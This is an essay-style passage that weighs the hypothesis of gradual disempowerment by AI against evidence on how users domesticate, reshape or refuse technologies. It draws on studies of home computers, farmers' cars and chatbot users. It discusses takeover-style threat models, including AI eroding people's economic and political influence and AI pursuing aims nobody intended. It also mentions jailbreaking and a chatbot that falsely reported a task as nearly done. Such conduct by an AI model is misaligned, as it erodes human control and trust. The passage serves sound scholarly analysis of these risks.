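# Users, domestication and non-adoption as limits on AI-driven disempowerment

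## Gradual disempowerment and the argument from users

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over human work and judgement piece by piece. Most earlier writing on catastrophic risk from AI described a sudden seizure of power by one or more very capable systems. The gradual version requires only that employers, officials and customers keep finding AI the better choice, so there is no single date on which control changes hands.

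Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the hypothesis and stated it most fully in *Gradual Disempowerment*. A shorter version went to the International Conference on Machine Learning the same year under the title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

People who study how households and workplaces adopt new machines can reply to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis that somebody has to want a machine, pay for it, learn it and keep using it. At each of those points, users have often delayed, adapted the machine to suit themselves, or refused. If the same holds for AI, disempowerment might happen much more slowly than the hypothesis suggests, stop partway, or never happen. Whether this reply works depends on exactly what it denies, so this section sets out the hypothesis first.

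### Six steps

The argument for gradual disempowerment has three steps. First, the large systems that societies run on, such as economies, governments and cultures, on the whole give people something like what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to. Second, people keep these systems responsive through deliberate acts such as voting, and also because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. Third, if AI supplies that labour and thought, both sources of influence weaken, and the systems may drift from what people want.

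Fourth, where a system already rewards something bad for people, AI can pursue that reward more efficiently than people did. Fifth, harm in one system spreads to others. For example, a company that grows rich by replacing its staff with AI can use the money to lobby for laws that favour more replacement. Finally, people can no longer command resources or change outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an existential catastrophe, a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, because people without that power may be unable to secure even food and safety.

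They also distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of power shrinks, though they may live comfortably, perhaps better than now. In absolute disempowerment, they lose the means to meet their basic needs.

### Explicit and implicit influence

Much of the argument depends on the second step. Explicit influence is the influence people exert on purpose, by voting, buying, striking or boycotting. Implicit influence is what they have because institutions need their labour, thought and cooperation, whether or not they mean to influence anything. (Kulveit and colleagues use the terms "explicit alignment" and "implicit alignment", where alignment means how well a system serves human interests.) Implicit influence is easy to overlook because every society has always had it.

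Their example is coffee. Hardly anyone who buys a cup means to direct the world economy, but an industry grows and sells coffee because people like it and can pay for it. Extending the example shows the worry. The drinkers can pay because somebody needs their labour, and the growers and baristas have some say over how the work is done because it stops without them. If machines replaced all these people, they would still like coffee, but they may no longer have the money or bargaining power to influence what the industry does.

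Governments depend on people too. A government funded by taxes on wages has to keep its people healthy, educated and reasonably cooperative, and it needs soldiers and clerks, who might refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, whose governments are funded by oil or other resources, so they need their citizens' work less and have less reason to grant them representation. The same might happen in a state that drew its revenue mainly from AI companies.

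Much explicit influence depends on implicit influence. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works only against an employer who needs the strikers. A boycott needs customers with money, and most people get their money from wages. It is less clear whether voting depends on implicit influence too. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on who should answer for the acts of AI agents, considers gradual disempowerment as an objection. Its reply relies only on explicit influence, arguing that the remedies for much of the problem are political because humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

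Kulveit and colleagues could grant that people keep the vote but doubt that it would still matter. David Duvenaud, one of them, compared the situation with monarchy in an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, saying that kings began with absolute power and ended as figureheads. The comparison is a bit too neat, because English kings lost power partly through open conflict (Charles I was executed, and James II fled the country). Still, the crown survived after kings lost their power, and the vote could also survive after voters lose theirs.

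The researcher Tom Davidson disputes the economic half of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper. Davidson grants that wages may vanish, but argues that people would still receive income as owners of the companies and machines, and that governments could tax whatever AI systems earned for themselves. People with money to spend would continue to shape what the economy makes, and culture with it. Davidson worries, however, that there are few owners. On this view, the convincing versions of the story either depend on AI that pursues aims nobody intended or end with most people losing influence to a few others.

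### Why refusing might be hard

Kulveit and colleagues name four incentives for adopting AI, of which competitive pressure is the most familiar. Once AI does a task as well as staff and more cheaply, a firm that keeps people on it pays more than rivals that switch. Similarly, a firm whose managers approve each decision moves more slowly than one that lets AI decide.

The second reason a firm may prefer AI to human workers is scalability. A firm that wants a thousand more trained workers must find them and wait for them to learn, but it can copy a working AI system for little more than the cost of running it. The third reason is a gap in governance. Employing people is much more heavily regulated than running AI, so an employer may prefer software even where a person would do the job equally well.

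The fourth incentive, anticipatory disinvestment, is unusual because it causes skills to decay before anyone has shown that a machine can replace them. Students who expect AI to do a job choose not to train for it, and employers who expect the same stop teaching it.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that decision-makers who resist will eventually lose their place to those who do not. They add that restraint by one firm or country alone will fail, because less restrained rivals will gain the advantage.

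These incentives are stronger for some than for others. A law firm might lose market share by writing its letters without AI, but a family would not. Much of the disagreement between proponents and critics of the hypothesis arises because they have different ones of these two cases in mind.

### The charge of determinism

The claim that resisters will be swept aside resembles technological determinism, a view familiar in the history and sociology of technology. It holds that technology develops by its own logic and society mainly adapts to it. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026), a paper on information retrieval, the field behind search engines, finds this view dominant in computing and applies the term to current talk of AI as inevitable. The paper argues that people who accept this inevitability limit themselves to delaying or softening the harms of a future they might have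 rejected. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) distinguishes strong determinism, in which technology dictates social change, from a weak form that allows influence in both directions but favours technical momentum. Jedlička calls the gradual disempowerment scenario determinist because all its feedback loops reinforce the loss of human power while the public stays passive.

The argument can sound deterministic. In his introduction to the Duvenaud interview, Wiblin says that AI able to do all human work "inevitably leads to" disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues are more guarded. They hold that intervention remains possible, which a thorough determinist would have to deny.

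The label also needs some care, because hardly anyone applies it to their own views. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* discusses a 2025 video lecture by the American senator Bernie Sanders, "AI could wipe out the working class", under this heading, but notes that Sanders never uses the term.

Allan Dafoe, who wrote a doctoral thesis on technological determinism and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described the idea's history in a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Writers of the 1960s to 1980s, including Langdon Winner and Jacques Ellul, treated technology as a force with its own direction. Ellul argued that people do choose, but under pressure to adopt whatever works best. Later, the social constructivists studied how particular machines were developed and found rival interests,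 competing designs and many dead ends. The bicycle's design, for example, was not settled in advance. The constructivists concluded that determinism was a mistake no serious person would defend.

Dafoe thinks the constructivists were right about the cases they studied but wrong to dismiss broader patterns. Interviews and close observation can explain why one design won in one place, but they are poor at explaining why the number of transistors on a chip rose so steadily that engineers could predict it years ahead, or why Germany and Japan returned to their pre-war growth paths within a decade of devastation. The constructivists liked to say that technology merely opens a door and people decide whether to walk through. Dafoe replies that military and economic competition "forces us through". Many groups can ignore a new technology, but once one group gains an advantage from it, the others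 must follow or lose resources to that group. This tendency of competition to make adopters grow and non-adopters shrink is called selection pressure.

On this reading, gradual disempowerment is a conditional claim that AI spreads despite people's objections if selection pressure is strong enough. Calling it determinist therefore does not refute it. A critic has to show that the competition is weaker, slower or easier to restrain than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. Studies of users are of limited help here because they are mostly close-up studies, and a finding that families adapted a device to their own purposes can be correct without bearing on what happens to whole industries over thirty years.

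### Five premises

With that in view, the argument from users goes like this:

1. People lose influence only if AI replaces their labour and judgement.
2. AI replaces labour and judgement only where someone adopts it and delegates decisions to it.
3. Households and workplaces decide much of this, and they delay, reshape or refuse.
4. Their choices survive pressure from rivals and governments.
5. Enough such choices keep institutions dependent on people.

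Therefore disempowerment is slower than the hypothesis implies, or partial, or avoidable.

Adoption here means using a technology at all, and delegation means handing a decision to an AI system so that no person makes it case by case. Everyone in an office can use AI without delegating any decisions to it. Davidson's reply is to doubt that all the people AI replaces would lose influence. Someone making the argument from users can accept that they would, but disputes how many people AI will replace.

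Each premise could be false. The claim that people lose influence only when AI replaces them fails if they can lose it while still doing their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, describes "situational disempowerment", in which, for instance, reliance on AI leaves someone with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that are not authentically their own. Teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone, and if such teams involved much of this distortion, important work would drift from human values even though humans were still doing it. Anticipatory disinvestment is another way to lose influence without being replaced, since a generation that never trains for a profession loses its hold on that profession whether or not AI takes over the work. Davidson's point about owners does not count against the premise. If owners keep their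 influence after AI has replaced their labour, then replacement is not sufficient for disempowerment, but the premise says only that it is necessary.

The second premise looks true by definition, because somebody always switches the AI on, but the argument works only if that somebody is a person who could have done otherwise and whose reluctance would have made a difference. This condition fails where AI arrives in an update to software the office already runs, or where AI systems come to choose and commission other AI systems. It also fails where the adopter is a stranger to the person affected. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may still apply for a loan at a bank that uses AI to decide, or read news that others wrote with it. Personal refusal offers no obvious protection from this indirect exposure, in which people are affected by AI that others use without using it themselves.

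The third premise contains two claims. The first is about who decides, and people in the same workplace may disagree. If a hospital's managers install a triage system that its nurses oppose, the workplace has made a choice that the nurses did not want. The premise fails if managers and software vendors make most of the choices that matter. The second claim is about what people do when the choice is theirs, and it fails if they mostly accept the technology. Adoption figures are relevant here, although a survey that counts everyone who has ever tried a chatbot reveals little about delegation. The premise could also fail if users resisted earlier machines because those machines were expensive or hard to learn. A system that takes instructions in ordinary speech removes much of that difficulty, so users might resist it less.

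The fourth premise is the most vulnerable. It is false if selection pressure is strong and quick. A firm could keep up a refusal for decades if it costs one per cent of sales each year, but will abandon it by the next set of accounts if it loses a third of its customers. The premise is also false if governments, afraid of falling behind their rivals, push AI on people who would have declined it.

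Davidson presses Kulveit and colleagues on this point, asking how strong the pressure to compete viciously is compared with leaders' own interest in keeping control. Davidson guesses that coordination will not be too hard, because few companies and few states lead in AI and governments can regulate the companies. One of the paper's authors, commenting under Zvi Mowshowitz's post *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, was more pessimistic but unsure. Even if every person or town had a perfectly loyal AI representative, the commenter argued, neighbouring towns with brilliant AI diplomats might still fail to stop an arms race. The commenter left open whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter at once.

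The last premise also depends on the word "enough", and nobody has put a number on it. The premise is false if refusals are concentrated in places where institutions do not need people anyway. If the citizens of an oil state rejected every new gadget, their government would be no more dependent on them, because its revenue comes from oil. The premise holds only if people remain necessary in the particular jobs and payments that keep firms and states going.

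A comment under Kulveit's post *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* describes how specialists in one part of society assume that another part, which they know less well, will take care of the problem. People who make the argument from users could easily do the same. Those who study households might trust workplaces to hold out, while those who study workplaces might trust the law.

### Slower, partial, avoidable

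The conclusion joins three claims with "or", and a good argument for one of them may not support the others.

"Slower" is a claim about rates, so the evidence for it would be how long earlier technologies took to spread and how much work now runs through AI in the places that have adopted it. Against the fourth premise, it has to show only that competition takes time, and it could be true even if everyone loses in the end. It also needs a baseline. One commenter under Kulveit's post complained that "gradual" sounds like many decades, when the pace of AI progress suggests anything from a few months to several years. A ten-year delay would matter a great deal on a timetable of months or years, but not much on one of many decades. The value of a delay also depends on what people do with it. Davidson argues that a slow threat lets people understand it as it unfolds and respond better than they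 could today, while Kulveit and colleagues expect the companies that gain from replacement to be shaping policy and opinion in the meantime.

Calling disempowerment "partial" is a claim about where the process stops. A long lag in adoption does not support that claim, because adoption may only be delayed. Supporting it would take refusals that lasted well after rivals had adopted, in work that institutions could not do without. "Partial" is also ambiguous. It could mean that some countries or occupations keep their influence, or that the loss is relative and never becomes absolute. It could also describe Davidson's outcome, in which a few owners keep their power and nearly everybody else loses it, though people who take comfort in "partial" presumably do not mean that.

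"Avoidable" means that people could prevent an outcome, whether or not they will. Kulveit and colleagues also think intervention is possible, so the two sides are closer than they look, but they deny that lone restraint will be enough. A household that does without a television avoids television for itself but leaves broadcasting unchanged, so any number of such households is weak evidence that lone restraint can prevent disempowerment. Better evidence would be cases in which refusal changed the course of a technology for everyone, including the people who wanted it, and the change lasted while competitors stood to gain by defecting.

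## Domestication: how households change what they adopt

Most households that buy a new machine keep it but use it somewhat differently than its maker intended. They find a place for it, make rules about it and put it to uses nobody advertised. Researchers call this domestication, in which users fit a technology into their routines, spaces and values, changing both its use and themselves. If people treat AI the same way, this would support part of the third premise of the argument from users, which says that households and workplaces delay, reshape or refuse new technology. But people who reshape a technology also keep it, so it is not obvious that domestication would slow disempowerment.

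Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley (1992) set out the idea of domestication in a chapter of *Consuming Technologies* about the televisions, telephones, video recorders and computers in people's homes. Haddon (2007), who worked with Silverstone for many years, writes in *Roger Silverstone's legacies* that the metaphor comes from the taming of wild animals. Haddon also recalls that media researchers of the 1980s mostly analysed programmes as texts, and that few had studied what people did in front of the set. Silverstone's group did case studies of 20 families, looking at who set the rules about each device and what people quarrelled over.

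### The moral economy of the household

A household belongs to the wider economy, where its members earn wages and buy goods, but inside the home people exchange things on other terms. Parents, for example, feed their children without charging them. Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley call the household a moral economy because its members' own values and history govern what they do with the things they bring in. The household may give a product a different meaning from the one advertisers gave it.

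They borrow an example from the anthropologist Igor Kopytoff, who suggested writing the biography of a car in Africa. It would cover who put up the money, who rides in the car, who borrows it, which garages repair it and what happens to the wreck. The biography of a French peasant's car would be different, even if both cars came off the same production line.

Televisions and telephones are harder to domesticate than refrigerators because they are also media. A television is a piece of furniture, but it also brings programmes, advertisements and other people's opinions into the house. Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley call this "double articulation". A family has to settle where the set stands and who may watch what. With a telephone, it has to worry about the cost of calls and about unwanted callers.

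### One computer, four processes

Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley divide domestication into four overlapping processes. To illustrate them, suppose a British family buys its first computer in 1983.

Appropriation is how a household acquires a technology, such as a home computer. The parents have read that computers help with schoolwork, and one of them imagines doing the household accounts on it. Their son wants games but knows not to say so. They argue about the price and agree that the computer is for homework, so the family has a view of what it is buying before the computer arrives.

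Objectification means giving a technology a place in the home, physically and symbolically. The computer uses the television as its screen, so at first it sits in the living room and competes with the evening's viewing. After some complaints, the parents move it to their son's bedroom, with an old portable television. It had looked like an investment in his education, but in the bedroom it looks like a toy.

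Incorporation means fitting the technology into the household's routines. The son is allowed to play for an hour after he finishes his homework. The parent who keeps the accounts types them in faithfully for a month, then goes back to a notebook because it is quicker.

Conversion is how the family uses and talks about the computer with people outside the household. The son swaps games at school, which gives him something to talk about with boys he hardly knew. His parents tell the neighbours that the computer is educational and don't mention the games.

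The family is invented, but the fate of its computer was common. Haddon (2011), in *Domestication analysis, objects of study, and the centrality of technologies*, recalls that British buyers in the early 1980s used home computers mainly for games, and that even the people promoting the machines struggled to think of other credible uses. Word processing took about a decade to overtake games. Haddon also gives a nice real example of conversion, in which people who worked from home showed visitors their equipment because they feared looking idle. (Readers who go to the literature should check the labels, since this article swaps the usual meanings of objectification and incorporation.)

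Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley concluded that the household "as often as not" changes the home computer much more than the computer changes the household's routines. The argument from users depends on something close to this, but their conclusion comes from close study of a small number of families, at a time when a computer could do little that a family needed. Haddon reports that the computer became more central to people's lives from the mid-1990s, when it could play sound and connect to the internet. People who arrange their social lives by mobile phone can become locked into having one. A chatbot that helps with homework, recipes and letters to the landlord might likewise be harder for a household to fit into its routines on its own terms than an early home computer was.

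### Users change too

Merete Lie and Knut Sørensen widened the idea in *Making Technologies Our Own?*, a collection they edited in 1996. They belonged to a group in Trondheim that came from technology studies, a field concerned with why machines take the form they do, and they asked how people go on shaping a technology after they buy it. They also looked beyond the home: one contributor studied hackers in computer clubs, and Sørensen later wrote about how Norway as a whole domesticated the car. In this wider version, people alter the technology, and in fitting it into their lives they also alter their own habits, skills and sense of who they are.

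Sørensen also thought that any settlement between a family and its machines was temporary, because needs change, children grow and couples split up. *Conceptualizing Re-Domestication* (Peil and Röser, 2023) gives an example from a project that interviewed 25 German couples at home several times between 2008 and 2016. In 2008 most of the couples kept the internet in a separate room, such as a study or basement, although wireless connections had been available since 2002 and some couples owned laptops, which they hardly ever moved. They associated the computer with work and did not want work in the living room.

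This suited couples who went online a few times a week. As they used the internet more, they began to complain that they spent their evenings apart, and some tried putting the computer in the living room or kitchen. By 2011 a slight majority had such an arrangement. Peil and Röser call this re-domestication, meaning that people renegotiate the place of a medium in their daily life. The couples made real choices, for reasons that had nothing to do with what the industry wanted, but their solution brought the internet into shared rooms, and by the end they used it throughout the house.

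### The farmer's car

The best-known case of users remaking a technology is that of rural Americans and the early car. Kline and Pinch (1996), in *Users as Agents of Technological Change*, begin with farmers' hostility to it. When rich city people first drove into the countryside at the start of the twentieth century, farmers called their cars "devil wagons". The cars killed chickens and made horses bolt, and some farm women no longer dared to take a buggy out. Counties in West Virginia and Pennsylvania banned cars. Farmers elsewhere ploughed up their own roads or strung barbed wire across them, and in Minnesota they shot a chauffeur in the back. In 1909 farmers near Sacramento dug ditches across several roads and trapped 13 cars.

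The campaign collapsed within a few years. Manufacturers had run out of rich customers in the cities, so they designed cheaper cars suited to country roads. Ford's Model T, which appeared in late 1908, was inexpensive, sat high off the ground and was easy to repair. Farm organisations came to accept the car at about the same time. By 1920, 30 per cent of farm households owned a car, compared with 24 per cent of other households.

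Farmers used their cars for farm and household jobs as well as transport. In 1903 a Kansas farmer, George Schmidt, advised readers of the *Rural New Yorker* to block up the back axle and run a belt from one wheel to a corn sheller, a saw or a pump. Others used cars to bale hay, press cider and run washing machines, and one rancher used a Cadillac to shear sheep. In 1915 a Maine farmer was doing so many jobs with his car that tax assessors could not decide whether it was a pleasure vehicle or farm machinery. The practice seems to have been fairly common. Of 23 New York farm families interviewed in the 1990s, seven recalled that they or their neighbours had used a car as a hay rake, a pickup truck or a source of power.

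Kline and Pinch call this interpretative flexibility, meaning that one object can be different things to different groups. The case of the rural car added to the constructivist account of the bicycle, which Pinch had helped develop, because farmers reinterpreted what the car was for after its basic design had settled.

The car also changed the people who adopted it. Nearly everyone who converted a car in this way was a man, and Kline and Pinch found only one exception, a woman who farmed on her own and pulled a hay rake with her car in 1918. Skill with machinery was already part of what it meant to be a farm man, and the car reinforced this. Some women who had driven buggies never learned to drive and became more dependent on their husbands. Others could travel farther but had less time to rest. One Ohio woman drove 41 miles to Cleveland, visited her daughter, shopped and still had supper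 on the table, but only by fitting more work into the day.

Carmakers disagreed about how to respond. In 1906 the *Rural New Yorker* asked seven manufacturers about using a car as a stationary engine. Six were firmly against it, mainly because it could damage the engine or the gears, and the seventh was equivocal. Ford, which was not among the seven, spent years publishing stories about farmers who sawed wood and ploughed with its cars, and advertised the Model T as "the universal car". Other firms sold kits that took power from a car safely. By 1919 the *Rural New Yorker*, which had been telling readers to buy a separate engine, recommended the kits instead.

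The flexibility ended as firms began to sell a separate machine for each job, and the car went back to being used for travel. Tractors took over field work and trucks took over hauling. Electricity reached farms, and farm families could buy electric washing machines in the prosperous years after the Second World War.

Farmers decided what the car was for, and industry followed them for a while. It helped that they were a large market and could get at the engine. But deciding how to use their own cars did not give them control over what the car did to the countryside. Early critics had feared that it would ruin the village store, the local church and the one-room school. Kline and Pinch observe that this complaint eventually died out because the countryside had changed in the way the critics feared.

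### Chatbots in daily life

With generative AI, many people do not get past appropriation. *Framework Domestication of AI Tools in the Everyday Lives of Croatian Citizens* (Mravunac, Žagi and Petrović, 2026) found that 54.5 per cent of Croatians use AI tools, 26.7 per cent often and 27.8 per cent occasionally, while 45.5 per cent do not. Only 23.6 per cent do not use them at all, so the other non-users, about a fifth of citizens, have probably at least tried one. The main reasons for non-use were lack of knowledge, lack of interest and distrust. Which of these is most common matters a great deal for the argument from users, because distrust might last for decades, while someone could teach a non-user the basics in an afternoon.

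Other people appropriate AI in company. Heuser and Vulpius (2026), in *‘Grandma, tell that story about how to make napalm again’*, observed two Reddit forums, one for ChatGPT and one for the image generator Midjourney, in the early phase of public enthusiasm. They describe users playing in three ways, by jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules), role-playing and exploring "what if" scenarios. Most of this had no practical purpose. Strangers found out what the systems were by playing with them and showing each other the results, as the 1992 account pictured a family doing at home. Heuser and Vulpius think these habits could influence how everyone else takes up generative AI, though people who post in such forums are hardly typical.

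*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines ordinary use through the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates at an American university, which contain 1,631 conversations and 10,536 messages, including ChatGPT's replies. Two researchers sorted 1,882 messages by hand to develop a set of categories, and GPT-4o then labelled the full collection. The team compared GPT-4o's labels with human judgement on 100 messages in each main category. Agreement ranged from 0.75 to 0.91, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

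Ammari and colleagues describe five "use genres", or habitual ways of using ChatGPT. In by far the most common one, students treated it as a workhorse: they pasted in a question, took the answer and left after a turn or two. The phrase "Group of answer choices", which comes from pasted multiple-choice questions, appears 1,391 times. In the other four, students treated ChatGPT as a companion of sorts, corrected its mistakes, used it to test their own understanding and worked out how far to trust it.

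The students' corrections are the best evidence of reshaping. One student worked through a chemical engineering derivation step by step and caught ChatGPT leaving out the density. Others rephrased, started again or ordered the model to give the answer they wanted, and some became more polite after an error, as if to coax it. Ammari and colleagues call this skill repair literacy and note that nobody had taught it to the students. It was far from universal. Only 10 of the 36 students used ChatGPT in any depth to check their own understanding, and only 7 openly questioned how far they could trust it. When ChatGPT recommended a novel that did not exist, one student did not object, asked one unrelated question and ended the conversation.

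The four processes fit these students reasonably well. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied them in *From Tutor to Confidant*, an earlier analysis of the same histories. Because ChatGPT is not a physical object, objectification meant learning how to talk to it and building up a personal stock of prompts. Use fell during the spring, summer and winter breaks, which is evidence of incorporation. Conversion meant working out what the university and other students would find acceptable.

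The earlier analysis also emphasized emotional support, which the later one found to be rare. In the 2026 version, only a handful of messages express real personal difficulty, and nearly all of those have a practical aim, such as drafting an email that mentions it. Since the same team read the same conversations so differently, the genres should be treated with some caution. Chat histories also cannot show whether a student felt free to do without ChatGPT. Learning that would take interviews like those with graduate students who use AI under pressure.

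Replika is a companion chatbot built for emotional support. In late 2023, Depounti and Natale interviewed 20 women aged 22 to 61 who used it (*Wild dreams and small routines*, 2025). All opened the app at least once a day. One talked to her Replika each morning and after work, and called it on Thursdays, when she had to shop for groceries for her job and needed encouragement to face people. Another asked hers what to buy when the shop had no paneer, and it suggested tofu. A third told hers she would be mopping the floor that day, and it proposed a mopping party. Replika's makers recommend it as a friend rather than an assistant, but one woman had trained hers to manage her diet.

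Many of the women also wondered whether their Replika was conscious, and some thought it might be a new species or a spiritual being. Depounti and Natale argue that these grand ideas helped the women make the chatbot part of ordinary life, because they made chores more interesting. They recruited the women from online communities of keen users, so the interviews show what successful domestication looks like but not how often it happens.

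### When the maker can change the machine

Domestication theory developed around objects that stayed the same after a family bought them, but some Replika users found that their chatbots changed. In February 2023, new filters limited what the chatbots could say. One woman believed that her Replika was suffering. Another had talked to hers every day in 2020, when it had opinions about books and politics and identified as a Black man. She said that after the updates it told her it was an AI and seemed to have no thoughts of its own. Depounti and Natale interpret this disclaimer as an attempt at transparency, but it led some women to suspect that somebody was making their Replika hide its feelings.

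These women had spent months or years fitting a chatbot into their lives when its maker changed it remotely, which is a problem whether or not chatbots have feelings. They could complain, leave or find a new way of understanding it, but they could not keep the old version. The manufacturers who disapproved of farmers' uses of cars in 1906 could only warn people not to jack up the wheels. If they had been able to alter cars they had already sold, they might have stopped the practice within a week. The farmers' freedom depended on manufacturers being unable to do this, but AI companies can change their products whenever they like. When two of the students pasted in a jailbreak that was circulating, ChatGPT refused to do what they wanted.

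A defender of the theory could reasonably reply that television programmes changed every day too, and that double articulation was meant to cover such change. If domestication never ends, as Peil and Röser say, then an update is one more disturbance, like a new baby or a divorce, and people will domesticate the thing again. The theory's founders also recognised that makers limit users. Silverstone and Haddon (1996), in *Design and the domestication of information and communication technologies*, held that design and marketing constrain consumers in ways they mostly cannot see. Makers also do some of the domestication in advance. The first radios were a mass of visible wires and valves, and sales to ordinary households rose sharply with sets in wooden cabinets that matched the furniture.

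Silverstone and Haddon also found that users can force a maker to change its plans. Philips launched the CD-i, a multimedia player, expecting to sell it first to people who wanted to improve themselves. The actual buyers were different and wanted different software, so the company had to rethink its strategy. In two of the four households Silverstone and Haddon studied, the owner had given the machine away or stopped using it within six months.

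Domestication describes how people adopt chatbots, but it explains less about the power they have over them. A new television programme did not change the set, the off switch or the family's rules, whereas an update to a chatbot can change the product that people built their habits around. Users have real power because they can stop using a product, but stopping is easiest when the product is marginal. The CD-i's buyers lost a gadget. A woman who has talked to her Replika every morning for four years would lose much more, as would a student in exam week who no longer uses anything but a chatbot.

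The maker also has a hand in the timetable. Replika rewards users who log in seven days running with virtual coins and gems, and two of the women described collecting them as a priority. Incorporation was supposed to be the household's own work. (A third woman often missed the reward and did not much mind, so the scheme has its limits.)

A second assumption is that somebody decides to use the technology. The rule about an hour of games after homework works because the boy has to switch the computer on. AI agents can carry out a task through many steps without approval at each one, and an assistant that starts tasks unprompted removes the decision that such a rule governs. A family can let a telephone ring, but if an assistant has already answered the email or paid the bill, they find out afterwards. They can still make rules about delegation, such as which tasks the assistant may do, how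 much it may spend and whom it may write to. Those rules would last only as long as the maker kept the settings from one version to the next.

### Use and ownership

The students in Ammari and colleagues' study examined ChatGPT's answers, sometimes closely, but took almost no interest in ChatGPT. In more than ten thousand messages nobody asked which version it was, or whether it stored what they typed. Researchers on domestication have had a similar blind spot. Haddon admits that by asking how people manage technology they paid less attention to its consequences, including whether it gives people more power or less. (Whether people feel more in control is a different question again.)

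Users in these cases had no influence over who owned, updated or made money from a technology, except by choosing whether to buy it. Makers could often profit from users' inventiveness. Ford used its customers' improvisations as cheap advertising for years. The 2025 analysis of the student conversations describes the students' corrections as invisible work that helps to train and improve AI systems, though the chat histories alone could not show whether OpenAI used them for that.

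People do control what a technology means to them and, within limits, what they use it for. This control is valuable, and it counts against accounts in which everyone uses a technology as its designers intended. But it does not give people implicit influence, which they have because institutions need their work. A family could domesticate ChatGPT thoroughly by allowing it for homework, banning it at dinner and keeping it away from the household accounts, and the mother's employer could still give her job to the same model.

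## Does reshaping AI keep people in control?

Domesticating a chatbot does nothing to protect the parents' jobs, but it might give a family influence in other ways. Someone who can write a better letter, understand a diagnosis or prepare for a difficult meeting may get more out of employers and officials. But feeling capable is different from being able to act, and neither is the same as having a say over institutions. A man who feels fluent in Spanish after a month with a chatbot tutor may find in Madrid that he isn't. If he is fluent, he may find work there, but he has no more say over Spanish labour law.

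The argument from users depends on people keeping a say over institutions, but most studies of AI users look at how capable people feel or what they can do. Researchers on television audiences had a similar dispute in the 1980s. Some had found that viewers interpreted programmes in their own ways, and concluded that viewers were powerful. Morley, who had helped Silverstone and Hirsch set out the idea of domestication, disagreed in *Television audiences and cultural studies* (1992). He argued that a viewer who reinterprets the news has far less power than the organisation that decides what the news is. He quoted a fellow researcher, Ien Ang, who warned against equating "active" with "powerful".

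### Fifty-one daily users

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest look at what people feel they gain from AI. It is an ethnography of 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore, carried out between April and June 2025. The main participants recorded videos about three experiences with AI, then gave interviews of about two hours at home or at work, and many went through their recent chats with the interviewer. In each country, the researchers also interviewed four of the main participants alongside a friend or relative, who could contradict them. Google paid for the study and employed four of its nine authors, including the lead author. The other five worked at the consultancy Gemic.

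Most participants said that AI had made them more able to shape their own lives. Beacock and colleagues sort these gains into five kinds of agency:

- Instrumental agency is the ability to get tasks done. Liam, in the United States, photographed a broken door and learned the name of the part he needed.
- Cognitive agency is the ability to think clearly and form opinions.
- Affective agency is the ability to understand and manage one's feelings.
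- Relational agency is the ability to deal with other people. Teddy, a salesman, had AI work out an interviewer's personality from a LinkedIn profile.
- Structural agency is the ability to navigate and shape complex systems and institutions. Koh, in Singapore, learned enough about his son's autism to judge whether the clinicians knew their business.

Participants reported gains in structural agency less often than any other kind. Many felt more capable but no more able, or even less able, to influence the labour market, government or technology. Elsa, an actor and writer in Germany, felt powerless over what AI would do to society: "I can't stop it." One likely reason is that a chatbot helps one person at a time, while institutions mostly change when people act together or when the law changes.

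The definition of structural agency also combines the ability to navigate an institution with the ability to shape it, though a person can have one without the other. Koh could choose better clinicians, and job applicants who had AI translate technical job descriptions could win more interviews, but neither changed how the clinic or the employer worked. Angela, an American working several jobs, comes closest to being an exception, because she credited AI with helping her get an abusive manager fired.

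Errors did little to put these users off. Rhonda, who runs a small business, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, leaving her to do it herself. She kept using it because she also credited it with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. Sal, a medical student, laughed off investment advice based on an invented figure, saying, "It isn't supposed to be reliable."

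Theories of trust in machines, many dating from the 1980s, predict that trust grows when a machine performs well and falls when it fails. Beacock and colleagues found that people instead weighed errors against what they felt AI had done for them overall. If this is generally true, users will not abandon AI just because it makes mistakes, which removes one reason to expect them to hold back. But the researchers recruited people who still used chatbots every day, so the study probably missed anyone who had quit for good after a failure like Rhonda's.

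### Who sets limits

Participants varied widely in how far they let AI into their lives. Beacock and colleagues attribute much of this variation to what they call situational stability, or how predictable a person's daily life is, given their money, housing, health and friends. Angela, who had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her family, called her chatbot her nutritionist, her adviser and her "big sister", and said that her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with plenty of friends, used AI for administration, lesson planning and proofreading, and saw no point in talking to it about his feelings.

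People like Angela used AI with the fewest limits because it filled gaps that family, friends and public services had left. They also hoped for more from it and reported the largest gains. Confidence also affected how people used AI. When ChatGPT got stuck, Teddy switched to a rival chatbot, DeepSeek. Lila, who had doubted herself long before she used AI, kept revising the same emails with it and then blamed herself for the wasted time.

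The people who restricted AI's role in their lives tended to be those who could most easily have managed without it, which complicates the argument that users can limit disempowerment. Domestication theory describes how households make rules for a new technology, and making rules is easier for people who have time, support and some confidence in their own judgement.

These gains are all self-reported. Beacock and colleagues accept that some may be illusory, and that AI could raise people's confidence while weakening abilities they will need later. Several participants worried about this too. Travis, an American who used AI for data analysis, had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum.

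### What people hand over

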